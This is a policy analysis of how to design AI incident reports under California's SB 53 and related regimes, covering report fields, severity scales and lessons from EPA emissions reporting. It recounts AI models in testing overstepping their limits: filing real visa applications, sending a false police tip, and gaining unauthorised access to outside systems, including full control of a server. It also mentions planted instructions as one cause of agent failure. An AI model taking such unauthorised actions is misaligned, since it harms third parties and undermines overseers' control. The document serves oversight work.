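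Staff with access to the full reports could try to match them by company and date. That would often work while there are few incidents, but would be unreliable if one office recorded the date of occurrence and another the date of detection. For the Philadelphia tip, those dates are ten weeks apart. Reports would be harder still to match if a developer had several similar incidents in the same month.

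The AI Incident Database shows how much merging of reports can be needed. Abraham and colleagues counted about 5,300 reports in the database in October 2025, covering 1,200 incidents, so an analyst who counted each report as an incident would overstate the total more than fourfold. A regulator's ratio of reports to incidents will be lower, because the database collects many news stories about the same event.

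A shared identifier would solve most of this with little effort. When the developer detected an incident, it would create a random number and put that number on every version of its report, whoever received it. The notice to an affected organisation would carry the same number, which the organisation could quote in its own reports. If a victim noticed the incident first, as Hugging Face did, it might create a separate number, and the office would record that both numbers referred to the same incident. Each state could then publish the numbers behind its totals, and outsiders could count each incident once without learning which company was involved.

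An identifier doesn't reduce the paperwork. CIRCIA also excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it must already send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share it. Nobody can judge how well this works until the rule takes effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more centralised system, in which companies would submit reports under the GDPR and several cybersecurity laws through a single entry point.

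The Commission's proposal would also extend the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and limit notifications to breaches likely to pose a high risk. If lawmakers adopt those terms, the number of notifications should fall sharply, even if companies suffer as many breaches as before. A regulator that simplifies its rules can keep counts comparable over time by recording which old reports would have met the new definition.

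Agencies also need different information from a report. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers need to tie reporting to public policy purposes before they can harmonise it. An investor needs to know the financial effect of an incident, while a cyber defence agency needs to know how the attackers got in. A single form that covered every agency's questions could be longer than any form it replaced. A common core with the identifier, the dates and a few basic facts would be better, with a separate attachment for each agency that needs more.

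### The federal channel for AI incidents

AI developers gained another recipient for incident reports in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions by its models, President Trump's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

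This kind of channel could alert the government faster than any of the state laws, since it can connect a developer directly to national security agencies. But its legal basis is weak, and participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means a company must report on first suspicion or after confirming what happened. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

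Developers also have a separate federal route. In voluntary guidance published in October, NIST, NSA and CISA ask them to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to those agencies, whereas the task force covers a broader range of events, including jailbreaks. A developer might therefore report an agent's escape to both the agencies and the task force, but a jailbreak only to the task force.

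The division of work is still unclear. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. NIST's slides from that workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal notification to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. The federal channel so far combines features of both. Officials demand reports as though they were compulsory, but they have not published a trigger or a deadline, so no one can tell when a report is missing.

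The Philadelphia episode already involved several recipients. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the company briefed the White House about the cases involving government websites and notified each agency concerned. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request. A researcher who later obtained the White House and agency records would need an identifier to match them reliably with the published cases.

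One report could in principle satisfy both federal and Californian authorities. The federal rules that California may accept in place of its own include a "guidance document", so even voluntary guidance could qualify. That guidance could in effect become binding on a developer that chose this route, because failing to follow it would violate SB 53.

California should be slow to use this power while the federal channel has no fixed deadline and does not require reports to be shared with the states. New York avoids most of this difficulty by requiring a copy of each federal report, which gives the state its own record to analyse and adds almost no work for the developer.

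SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general to share incident reports with the federal government, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but that exemption would not bind a federal agency that received a copy, so the two governments would need to agree on confidentiality first. Otherwise, a developer might write less in its report to the state because it could not tell who might eventually read it.

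## Designing the incident report form

An identifier, a few dates and some basic facts are enough for agencies to count incidents and match each other's records. Agencies need more fields to learn why incidents happen or which models are involved. Each extra field takes developers time to fill in and gives their lawyers another answer to worry about, so drafters should know what each field is for.

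### What California's four items allow

Under SB 53, the state's reporting channel must collect only four items.

| Item | What an analyst can do with it | What an analyst still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Count incidents by month or year | Measure how long detection took |
| Reasons the event qualifies | Sort incidents into the law's four kinds | Compare severity within a kind |
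| Short, plain statement | Read each case and look for themes | Count a feature that some companies leave out |
| Whether internal use was involved | Separate incidents inside the company from others | Tell a safety test from routine internal work |

None of these items identifies the model. If one developer filed five reports, the office could not tell whether they concerned one model or five. It also could not calculate an incident rate, because developers don't have to state how much they used the system.

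Companies could include any of the missing facts in the short statement, but they will choose different ones. Suppose the office receives 12 reports in a year and wants to know how many involved an agent with internet access. Five statements describe such an agent, one rules it out, and six don't mention internet access. The true number could be anywhere from 5 to 11. A question with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown" would narrow that range and take companies almost no effort to answer.

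The four items are a minimum, so California's Office of Emergency Services could add questions to its form. But the statute does not clearly require developers to answer the added questions. New York's office is better placed because it can add reporting requirements by rule.

### Four fuller templates

Drafters can borrow from several longer templates. The European Commission has published one for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The OECD published a framework of 29 criteria in 2025. That year CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed components for mandatory reports, drawing on practice in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Sidhu and colleagues compared the three approaches, counting the Commission's two templates as one, and then wrote their own.

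| Field | European Commission | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and detection, not formally defined | Timeline of the incident | Timeline of the incident | Start, end and detection, with definitions |
| System | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | How people used it, its autonomy, any interacting systems | Technical documents such as model cards | Model and version, intended and actual use, autonomy, connected tools |
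| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with detailed categories | Detailed categories from the start | Description plus a checklist of suspected factors |
| Harm | Main types and severity | Main types and severity | Also how often it occurs and whether anyone can repair it | Checklist of types, number of people affected, economic damage |
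| Who was affected | Users | Many groups, including children, businesses and trade unions | Affected people and organisations | Users and non-users |

The Commission's product numbers suit a device whose software is fixed at the factory. They are less informative about a model that customers use over the internet, because the developer can change its instructions or safeguards without releasing a new product. The OECD's questions about autonomy and interacting systems are more useful for AI agents.

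The template by Sidhu and colleagues is the easiest of the four to adapt because it handles uncertainty and follow-up reports. But its required checklist of harm types has no option for an agent that broke through a limit without hurting anyone, so a developer reporting a near miss would have to choose "other". The template also lacks SB 53's question about internal use. It defines an incident's end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, which is hard to apply to an agent that finished its task weeks before anyone noticed a problem. It would be clearer to ask for both the date of the agent's last unauthorised action and the date the developer made a repeat impossible.

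A well-designed form can't guarantee that a company's first explanation of an incident is correct. CSET recommends an independent investigative agency to find facts that the reporter cannot know at the time. Until such an agency exists, analysts should treat what the form lists as the cause as the developer's opinion.

### Extra fields for AI agents

An agent takes a series of actions, so a description of the outcome leaves out most of what an investigator needs. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) that traces an agent's failure to three groups of factors:

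- system factors, such as training data and learning methods
- contextual factors, such as the agent's tools or instructions that an attacker planted in its reading material
- cognitive errors, such as misinterpreting a request

Seven fields on a form can capture the main facts needed to tell these factors apart.

| Field | What it helps an analyst decide |
|---|---|
| Instructions, including prohibitions | Whether the agent broke a rule or nobody had written one |
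| Tools, permissions and network access, both intended and actual | Whether the agent got round a barrier or the barrier was missing |
| Recent changes to the setup | Whether a change caused the failure |
| Safeguards that were on or off | Whether customers' versions might fail in the same way |
| Human and automated oversight at the time | Whether anyone could have stopped the agent |
| Who built and ran the environment | Whether several incidents share a supplier |
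| Location and period of the activity log | Whether an investigator can check the account later |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. An incident report form should therefore have separate fields for intended and actual network access. With only one field, one engineer might enter the planned setting and another the real one. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that a model had broken through a working barrier when no barrier was in place.

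The same outside partner had built all four tests. A form field for who built each test would have revealed this, and a regulator could then have asked other developers whether they used the same partner. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. A reader who didn't know this might overestimate the danger from the released versions.

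The form needs only a reference to the log, provided that the developer has a duty to keep the full transcripts. Transcripts can contain personal data and trade secrets, and an office has no use for most of them.

### How many fields reporters will complete

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run or proposed by AI developers, cybersecurity organisations and public databases. The forms varied widely in length, as these examples show. A range means that the number of fields depends on earlier answers.

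| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the security platform Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through the security platform HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 |
| OECD | 7 | 29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a project on attacks against AI systems | 15 | 53 |

Longer forms did not always collect the right facts. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. Only two had a field for whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. Recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first.

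Before building the reporting system FLARE-AI, researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted short forms, but recipients wanted detail. The resulting form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Early yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm, determine which later questions appear. FLARE-AI produces each report in a machine-readable format, so one submission can go to several recipients.

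These design ideas apply to a disclosure law better than the field counts do, because most of the surveyed forms serve volunteers, who may give up halfway through. A frontier developer has a legal duty to report and employs people who know the answers, so a law can require 20 or 30 fields in a final report without losing many reports. The researchers describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not for legal compliance, and have not yet measured whether it increases reporting.

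If a developer answers that no outsider was affected, the form may skip the follow-up question about how many were. The database should record that question as "not applicable", because analysts cannot tell an empty cell from a refusal to answer.

### Coded fields, free text and missing answers

Coded fields, which offer a fixed list of answers, are easy to count but can record only what their designers anticipated. Free text can describe new kinds of failure, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. A sensible form uses coded fields for facts that apply to nearly every incident, such as whether the agent had internet access, and free text for the sequence of events. A prompt such as "list the agent's actions in order, without explaining them" will produce more comparable answers than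 "describe the incident".

Codes can look more precise than they are. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. An office can test this by having two reviewers code the same reports separately. Their raw rate of agreement can mislead, because reviewers who both use one category most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

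kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers sort 100 reports into "model failure" and "setup failure" and agree on 80. Each puts 80% of the reports under "model failure". By chance they would agree on 68%, which is 0.8 × 0.8 for the first category plus 0.2 × 0.2 for the second. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With a score that low, the office should rewrite the definitions before it publishes a trend in either category.

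Blank answers can distort results even more. Suppose 20 reports include an optional question about whether the incident affected an outside organisation. Four developers answer yes, eight answer no and eight leave it blank. The share of incidents recorded as affecting an outside organisation is 20% if the analyst counts the blanks as no, 33% if the analyst drops them, and 60% if the analyst counts them as yes.

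Sidhu and colleagues suggest that facts that are hard to assess early, such as the number of users harmed, may be better as optional fields or in follow-up reports. For a legal duty, it would be better to require an answer but accept "unknown". This adds almost no work and shows whether a reporter didn't know the answer or skipped the question. In their own template, reporters mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. An estimate should come with a low and a high figure, since "about 1,000" could mean 900 to 1,100 or 100 to 10,000.

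A developer could abuse this option by marking everything unknown, so the form can require a reason for each unknown and the date by which the developer expects an answer. If an answer is still unknown in the final report, the developer should explain what it did to find out.

### Measuring severity

An office can keep severity scores consistent by collecting facts and assigning the scores itself, instead of leaving the scoring to each company as the federal guidance does. The facts would include deaths, injuries, financial losses, the number of organisations affected and the level of access the agent gained. If the office later improved its scale, it could rescore old reports from the same facts.

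For agents, one score is not enough. An agent that takes over a server and does nothing there has caused little harm, but it has shown an ability that could cause a great deal. A possible scale records the two separately:

| Code | Harm that occurred | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None known | It tried to pass a limit and failed |
| 1 | Small losses, quickly reversed | It passed a limit but stayed within its developer's systems |
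| 2 | Lasting loss at one organisation | It used an outsider's public service without permission |
| 3 | Injury, or lasting losses at several organisations | It entered an outsider's private system |
| 4 | Death | It gained administrator-level control of any system |

The attack on Hugging Face would score 4 for access, because the agents took full control of at least one server. It would probably score 1 or 2 for harm. Adding the two numbers would hide the difference between that attack and one by a less capable agent that did more damage. Averages would also mislead, since the step from 3 to 4 may be far larger than the step from 0 to 1. Analysts should instead publish the number of incidents at each level.

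The access column doesn't suit the theft of a model's weights or harm from a chatbot's advice, which would need their own scales.

### Identifiers and changing categories

Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body number each incident, but different agencies would then give the same incident different numbers, so the developer's shared identifier is the better choice.

Each model version also needs a persistent identifier. As Longpre and colleagues point out, the name Claude covers several model families, versions, modes and ways of accessing them. Many incidents involve versions that are never released to the public. For example, one of the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The developer should give each version a permanent code before testing begins and tell the office which code corresponds to which released product. An analyst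 could then check whether a failure found in testing recurred after release.

The categories will go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification by technical method written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in that classification. But frequent revisions can make counts from different years hard to compare. Suppose an office records 40 cases of "unauthorised use of an outside system" in 2027 and 55 in 2028. If it moves 30 of the 2028 cases to a new category for misuse of public web forms, the old category appears to fall from 40 to 25.

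The office can avoid this by making the new category a subdivision of the old one, so the two parts still add up to 55. When a new category doesn't fit within an old one, the office can code a full year of reports under both systems and publish both results. It should never give a retired code a new meaning. A rule that triggers a review of the categories once "other" exceeds, say, 15% of reports would keep the office from changing them constantly or neglecting them for too long.

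Causes and harms also need separate classifications. A missing network barrier could lead to a data leak or to no harm at all, and a single list of causes and harms would force the developer to choose which to report. The AI Incident Database hosts several classifications, but its editors have not applied any of them to every incident. A regulator that wants to track trends should choose one classification for causes and one for harms, and apply both to every report.

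### What belongs in each report

The fields can be divided among three reports according to when the developer is likely to know the answers.

| Report | Main use | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Raising an alarm | Incident number; developer and contact; model version; what the system did; date of detection; whether it is continuing; who may be affected and whether they know; whether it is public |
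| Interim report | Establishing the facts | Dates of the first and last actions; the seven agent fields; harm so far; steps to contain the incident |
| Final report | Learning causes and measuring trends | Contributing causes; number of occurrences; amount of use; final harm; search for similar events; repairs and their dates |

Sidhu and colleagues would include suspected causes and approximate harm in the initial report. That is reasonable for a report due after two weeks, but too much for a notice due within a day.

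The field on the search for similar events is easy to overlook. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that later turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

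Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is less than 0.01 per million. The second rate is lower because that search covered a lot of work that had little chance of producing such an incident, not because the models became 2,000 times safer. A final report should therefore state how many records the developer searched, how it chose them, what it left out and whether a person or a model reviewed them.

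### A worked example: the visa applications

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a State Department official's account of an incident at Anthropic. During testing, a model submitted 20 non-immigrant visa applications through the department's public web form, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody hacked its systems. Anthropic discovered the incident in late September and told the department on 8 October.

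Cross (2026) adds in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the model submitted the applications after practice environments failed to load. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic later switched off some live web capabilities in its tests, narrowed internet access and added oversight.

Anthropic's own account lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website" as one of four kinds of unintended action. Anthropic limited the detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems. The table below combines these accounts into a staged report. "Unknown" marks details the accounts leave unclear to outsiders, though Anthropic could probably supply many of them.

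| Stage | Field | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Developer | Anthropic | Known |
| First | Model version | A Claude model in testing | Version unknown |
| First | What the system did | Submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site | Known |
| First | Date of detection | Late September 2026 | Estimated |
| First | Continuing? | No, according to Anthropic | Known |
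| First | Affected party told? | Yes, on 8 October | Known |
| Interim | Dates of the actions | One in May, 19 in August | Months known, days unknown |
| Interim | Instructions and prohibitions | | Unknown |
| Interim | Intended access | Practice environments | Estimated |
| Interim | Actual access | The live website | Known; other tools unknown |
| Interim | Oversight at the time | | Unknown |
| Interim | Harm so far | No applications processed; no systems compromised | Known; staff time lost unknown |
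| Final | Contributing causes | Practice environments failed to load, and the model could reach the live site | Estimated |
| Final | Amount of use | Number of test sessions | Unknown |
| Final | Search for similar events | Anthropic reviewed transcripts | Number unknown |
| Final | Repairs | Less live web access, more oversight | Known; dates unknown |

Applications might have risen from one to 19 because the model had become more likely to use the live site, because Anthropic had run many more tests, or because one faulty test ran repeatedly. Knowing the number of sessions would help an analyst tell these explanations apart. Knowing the model version would settle whether the May and August applications belong in one incident record or two.

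SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. If the law had covered the event, a truthful report with only the four required items could have read:

- **Date:** August 2026
- **Reason it qualifies:** Unauthorised use of a government website
- **Statement:** During testing, a model submitted visa applications on a public website. None was processed.
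- **Internal use:** Yes

The completed form leaves out the May application because it has room for only one date. It also leaves out the number of applications, the delay before Anthropic noticed them, the failed practice environments and the repairs. A conscientious company might include all of this in its statement, but it wouldn't have to in order to comply.

The fuller report also helps when people disagree about severity. Anthropic described the impact of its cases as minimal, while the White House task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems." Under either description, the visa applications would score 0 for harm and 2 for access on the scale above. Some of the facts behind the harm score came from the State Department, so the form should include a short section for the affected organisation to complete.

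The extra fields would help most when an analyst compared this incident with the false murder tip that Philadelphia police received in July. EconoTimes reports that different models were responsible, but the fields for setting and actual access would show that in both cases Anthropic had let a model reach live websites and the model had submitted a public form. In four-item reports, the two would look like unrelated mistakes involving a visa office and a police force. The similarity suggests a weakness in how Anthropic set up its tests, and a regulator could then ask every other developer whether its models can submit forms on live websites during testing.

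## Making companies' risk disclosures comparable: the record of emissions reporting

The standing disclosures that SB 53 requires (safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk) might not show a regulator how other developers set up their tests. Each developer writes these documents in its own terms, so one may describe its test environments in detail while another leaves them out. American factories have reported pollution to the federal government since the late 1980s, under two systems that do far more to make companies' figures comparable.

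### Two systems for reporting pollution

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical report how much they released, treated, recycled, burned for energy or sent elsewhere, and what they did to reduce waste (EPA, *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data*, 2025). Anyone can look up the data, which covered over 53,000 facilities (EPA, 2019).

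Plants don't have to take new measurements for the inventory. They can use existing monitoring data or reasonable estimates, so two identical plants may report different releases. But nearly all the figures are in pounds, and each plant also reports the ratio of this year's production to last year's. If releases rise by 10% while production rises by 25%, releases per unit of output have fallen by 12%. The ratio adjusts releases for activity, as exposure does for incidents.

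The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP), whose data begin in 2010, is stricter about method. It mainly covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and underground injection sites report each year, according to EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025). EDGI's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Data Identifies Top Polluters* (2026) estimates that the data cover 85% to 90% of US emissions.

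The programme prescribes calculation methods for each type of source, but EPA's *GHGRP Methodology and Verification* notes that reporters can generally choose among several and can switch from year to year or within a year. A change in a plant's reported emissions may therefore reflect a change of method.

EPA's software checks for errors before and after a company submits its report. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) gives examples, such as checking that annual operating hours fall between 0 and 8,784, the number of hours in a leap year, and that quarterly figures add up to the annual total. Other checks compare a facility's data with data from similar facilities, its own earlier reports, and its reports to other agencies. Staff review the flagged items and ask the company to correct or explain any that look wrong. These checks catch slips and inconsistencies,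 but plausible false figures can get through.

| | TRI | GHGRP | SB 53's standing disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Mostly pounds of each chemical | Metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent | None |
| Method | Existing monitoring data or a reasonable estimate | Prescribed, with some choice | The developer decides |
| Who reports | Plants that handle more than a set amount | Mainly facilities that emit more than a set amount | Developers above a computing threshold and, for most duties, a revenue threshold |
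| What the public gets | Figures for each plant and chemical | Figures for each facility, though EPA delayed those for 2024 | Written documents; internal-use summaries are confidential |

### Whether comparable figures changed anything

The best evidence that comparability matters comes from the GHGRP. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) finds that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the programme disclosed the data, and attributes the cuts to benchmarking, in which facilities judged their own performance against their peers' figures. Concern about future legislation also seems to have motivated companies to measure and compare their emissions. They could make these comparisons because competitors reported in the same unit and by similar methods.

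The estimate needs some caution because many facilities had no comparable figures from before the programme began, which makes it hard to know how their emissions would have changed without it. An AI developer would learn less from its rivals' frameworks than a cement plant's operator learns from other cement plants' emissions, because the frameworks contain few comparable numbers.

Figures reported in a common unit can still be inaccurate. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton 2006) compared changes in the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) with changes in the concentrations measured by EPA monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always record similar ones.

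The researchers also looked at the first digits of the figures. In many sets of numbers that span a wide range, the share that starts with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. Where the monitors' readings followed it, accurate reports should have too, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow it.

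Neither test can prove that a particular plant misreported. A monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, and wind affects its readings. Innocent rounding can also skew the distribution of first digits. Comparing company reports with monitor readings was possible only because EPA had measurements that did not come from the companies. SB 53's disclosures can't be checked this way unless somebody outside the company tests the same models.

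### How thresholds create false trends

A plant must report a chemical to the TRI if it manufactures or processes 25,000 pounds in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way. The limits are lower for chemicals of special concern, according to compliance guidance from J. J. Keller Compliance Network. The amount released doesn't affect whether the plant must report, so a plant that uses 9,900 pounds and releases half of it can stay off the inventory, while one that uses 11,000 pounds and releases almost none has to report.

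Suppose ten plants each use 11,000 pounds of a chemical, and all of them cut back to 9,900.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 110,000 pounds | 99,000 pounds | −10% |
| Use at plants that must report | 110,000 pounds | 0 | −100% |

If a plant falls below a reporting threshold and stops reporting a chemical, an analyst who treats the missing reports as zeros would conclude that the plant no longer releases it. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear 2008) estimates that reporting thresholds could explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts. This is an upper limit because a plant's releases are unknown once it stops reporting.

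The GHGRP reduces this problem by requiring a facility that drops below 25,000 metric tons to keep reporting until it has stayed below that level for five years in a row, or below 15,000 metric tons for three. Analysts can then tell a small cut that crossed the threshold from a large one.

The AI laws have two thresholds, and each can create a false trend. A developer must issue a transparency report only for a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose it releases four such models in 2027 and four equally capable models in 2028, but better training methods bring two of the 2028 models below the threshold. The number of reports then falls by half. This problem is likely to grow, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing.

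The revenue threshold covers or exempts whole companies, so a developer whose revenue falls 2%, from $505 million to $495 million, no longer owes a framework, risk summaries or internal-use reports the following year. Because so few companies are covered, one exit can also change an average substantially. If four of six large developers test their models for a particular danger, the share is 67%. If one of the other two drops below the threshold, the share rises to 80% even though no company has improved its testing.

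Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the computing threshold or reorganise to avoid the revenue threshold. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, which makes that threshold harder to avoid. Staying below the computing threshold would be harder to detect because the law doesn't require developers to publish how much computing they used. Even Brookings seems unsure who is covered. It says that no current model meets the computing threshold, but that about five to eight companies fall under the law. These statements are hard to reconcile because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model that meets the threshold.

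A drafter can reduce these distortions in three ways. A company that falls below the revenue threshold could keep reporting for three more years, just as greenhouse gas emitters keep reporting for a time after falling below theirs. The office could publish the number of companies and models that entered or left each year, and calculate trends only from those present throughout. Developers already covered could also send a short notice of each model trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, with its name, release date and approximate computing total. If many models clustered at 9 × 10^25, the legislature would have reason to think companies were avoiding the threshold.

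### How a data series can stop

On 16 September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the GHGRP's source categories after the 2024 reporting year, and to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. It argued that the 2008 spending law behind the programme had told it to write a reporting rule but did not require continuous collection. It also argued that the Clean Air Act lets it demand information only for certain purposes, and that it had not used most of the data for those purposes since 2011. EPA acknowledged that this was a new reading of its powers. In 2009 it had written that the spending law did not limit how long it could collect the data.

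The proposal also cited the cost to companies, which EPA put at $303 million a year, an average of about $37,000 per reporter. In a February fact sheet, EPA (2026) added that the programme had no material impact on its core mission.

As of mid-October 2026, EPA had not finalized the repeal, but the data had largely stopped arriving. EPA first moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026, and environmental groups sued over the delay in April (Bloomberg Government, *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay*, 2026). On 8 October, EPA moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027 (EPA, *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027*, 2026). The data will therefore be more than eleven months late, if companies report it at all.

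Companies reported their 2024 emissions, but EPA delayed publishing the data. The Environmental Integrity Project obtained the figures through a public-records request and posted them as *2024 Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*. Another of the litigants, EDF, reports in *Green Groups Challenge Trump EPA's Efforts to Delay the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* that EPA closed the reporting portal for over a month in 2025, and that the administration refused to release the national greenhouse gas inventory, which EDF then obtained and published.

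Santarsiero (2026) reports in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* that many oil and gas companies asked EPA not to repeal the programme, but also pressed it to weaken a new method for calculating methane emissions. One consultant expected the new method to multiply some companies' reported methane by four to ten, and another expected a rise of roughly 16%. The gas producer EQT cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. A reader who didn't know about the change might think the company was leaking more methane.

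State programmes have fared differently depending on how their rules refer to the federal rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) found that California, Colorado, New York, Oregon and Washington had protected their rules from a federal repeal, generally by adopting the federal methods as of a particular date. New Jersey, Maryland, Massachusetts and Minnesota had not specified a version, so parts of their rules could become obsolete. Colorado still had trouble because it relied on EPA's reporting software, which was out of date for most reporters. It said it would accept late reports and began developing its own forms.

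SB 53 is better protected than the GHGRP in one respect, because its reporting duties are in the statute and a state agency can't remove them by rule. Fields that New York's office adds by rule would be easier to remove, which is a reason to put the most important ones in the statute. The statute should also specify what the data are for and require their continued collection, because EPA's case for repeal depended on the lack of both. If California lets developers follow a federal rule instead of its own, it should name a dated version of that rule so that a federal repeal doesn't end the duty.

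### What readers can compare in AI disclosures

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, so a reader can see whether each company has addressed them. Judging how well requires a scoring system, which the law doesn't supply. Stelling, Murray and colleagues built one in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), grading twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

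Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specify the capability level at which they would pause development. These were the most common gaps in the documents, and they prevent a reader from telling which of two companies is more cautious. The scores also depend on the graders' choice of criteria, and a company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing how it builds models.

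*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a later edition of the index that scored 14 developers in 2024, measured disclosure more broadly. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had also added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Like the emissions figures, the fall therefore combines a real change in openness with changes in the indicators and the companies scored. Scoring the same companies on the same indicators in both years would isolate the change in openness.

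Both assessments appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they describe what companies chose to publish. It is less clear whether the law has made the documents more informative. Brookings asks whether the reports will contain meaningful information or drift toward boilerplate. According to the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The problem is international. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance than in setting up institutions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

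The internal-use summaries are the easiest of the three disclosures to improve, because one state office receives them all. If five to eight companies each send one every three months, the office gets 20 to 32 a year, few enough for one analyst to read closely. The office could give every company the same table to fill in and use software like EPA's to flag missing versions, impossible percentages and sudden changes. Illinois will require machine-readable risk summaries, which would make such checks easier for published documents too.

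### What a law could standardise now

Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security weaknesses or helping with biological weapons. Lawmakers can require companies to describe their tests in the same way without first deciding which test is best.

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Test name and version | A revised test may be easier or harder |
| Exact model version, and whether it is the released one | The developer may have changed the model after testing |
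| Number of tasks and of attempts at each | More attempts raise the score |
| Tools, time and computing allowed | A model with better tools can do more |
| Safeguards on or off | The two results answer different questions |
| Who ran the test and when | An outside tester may have had less time or access |
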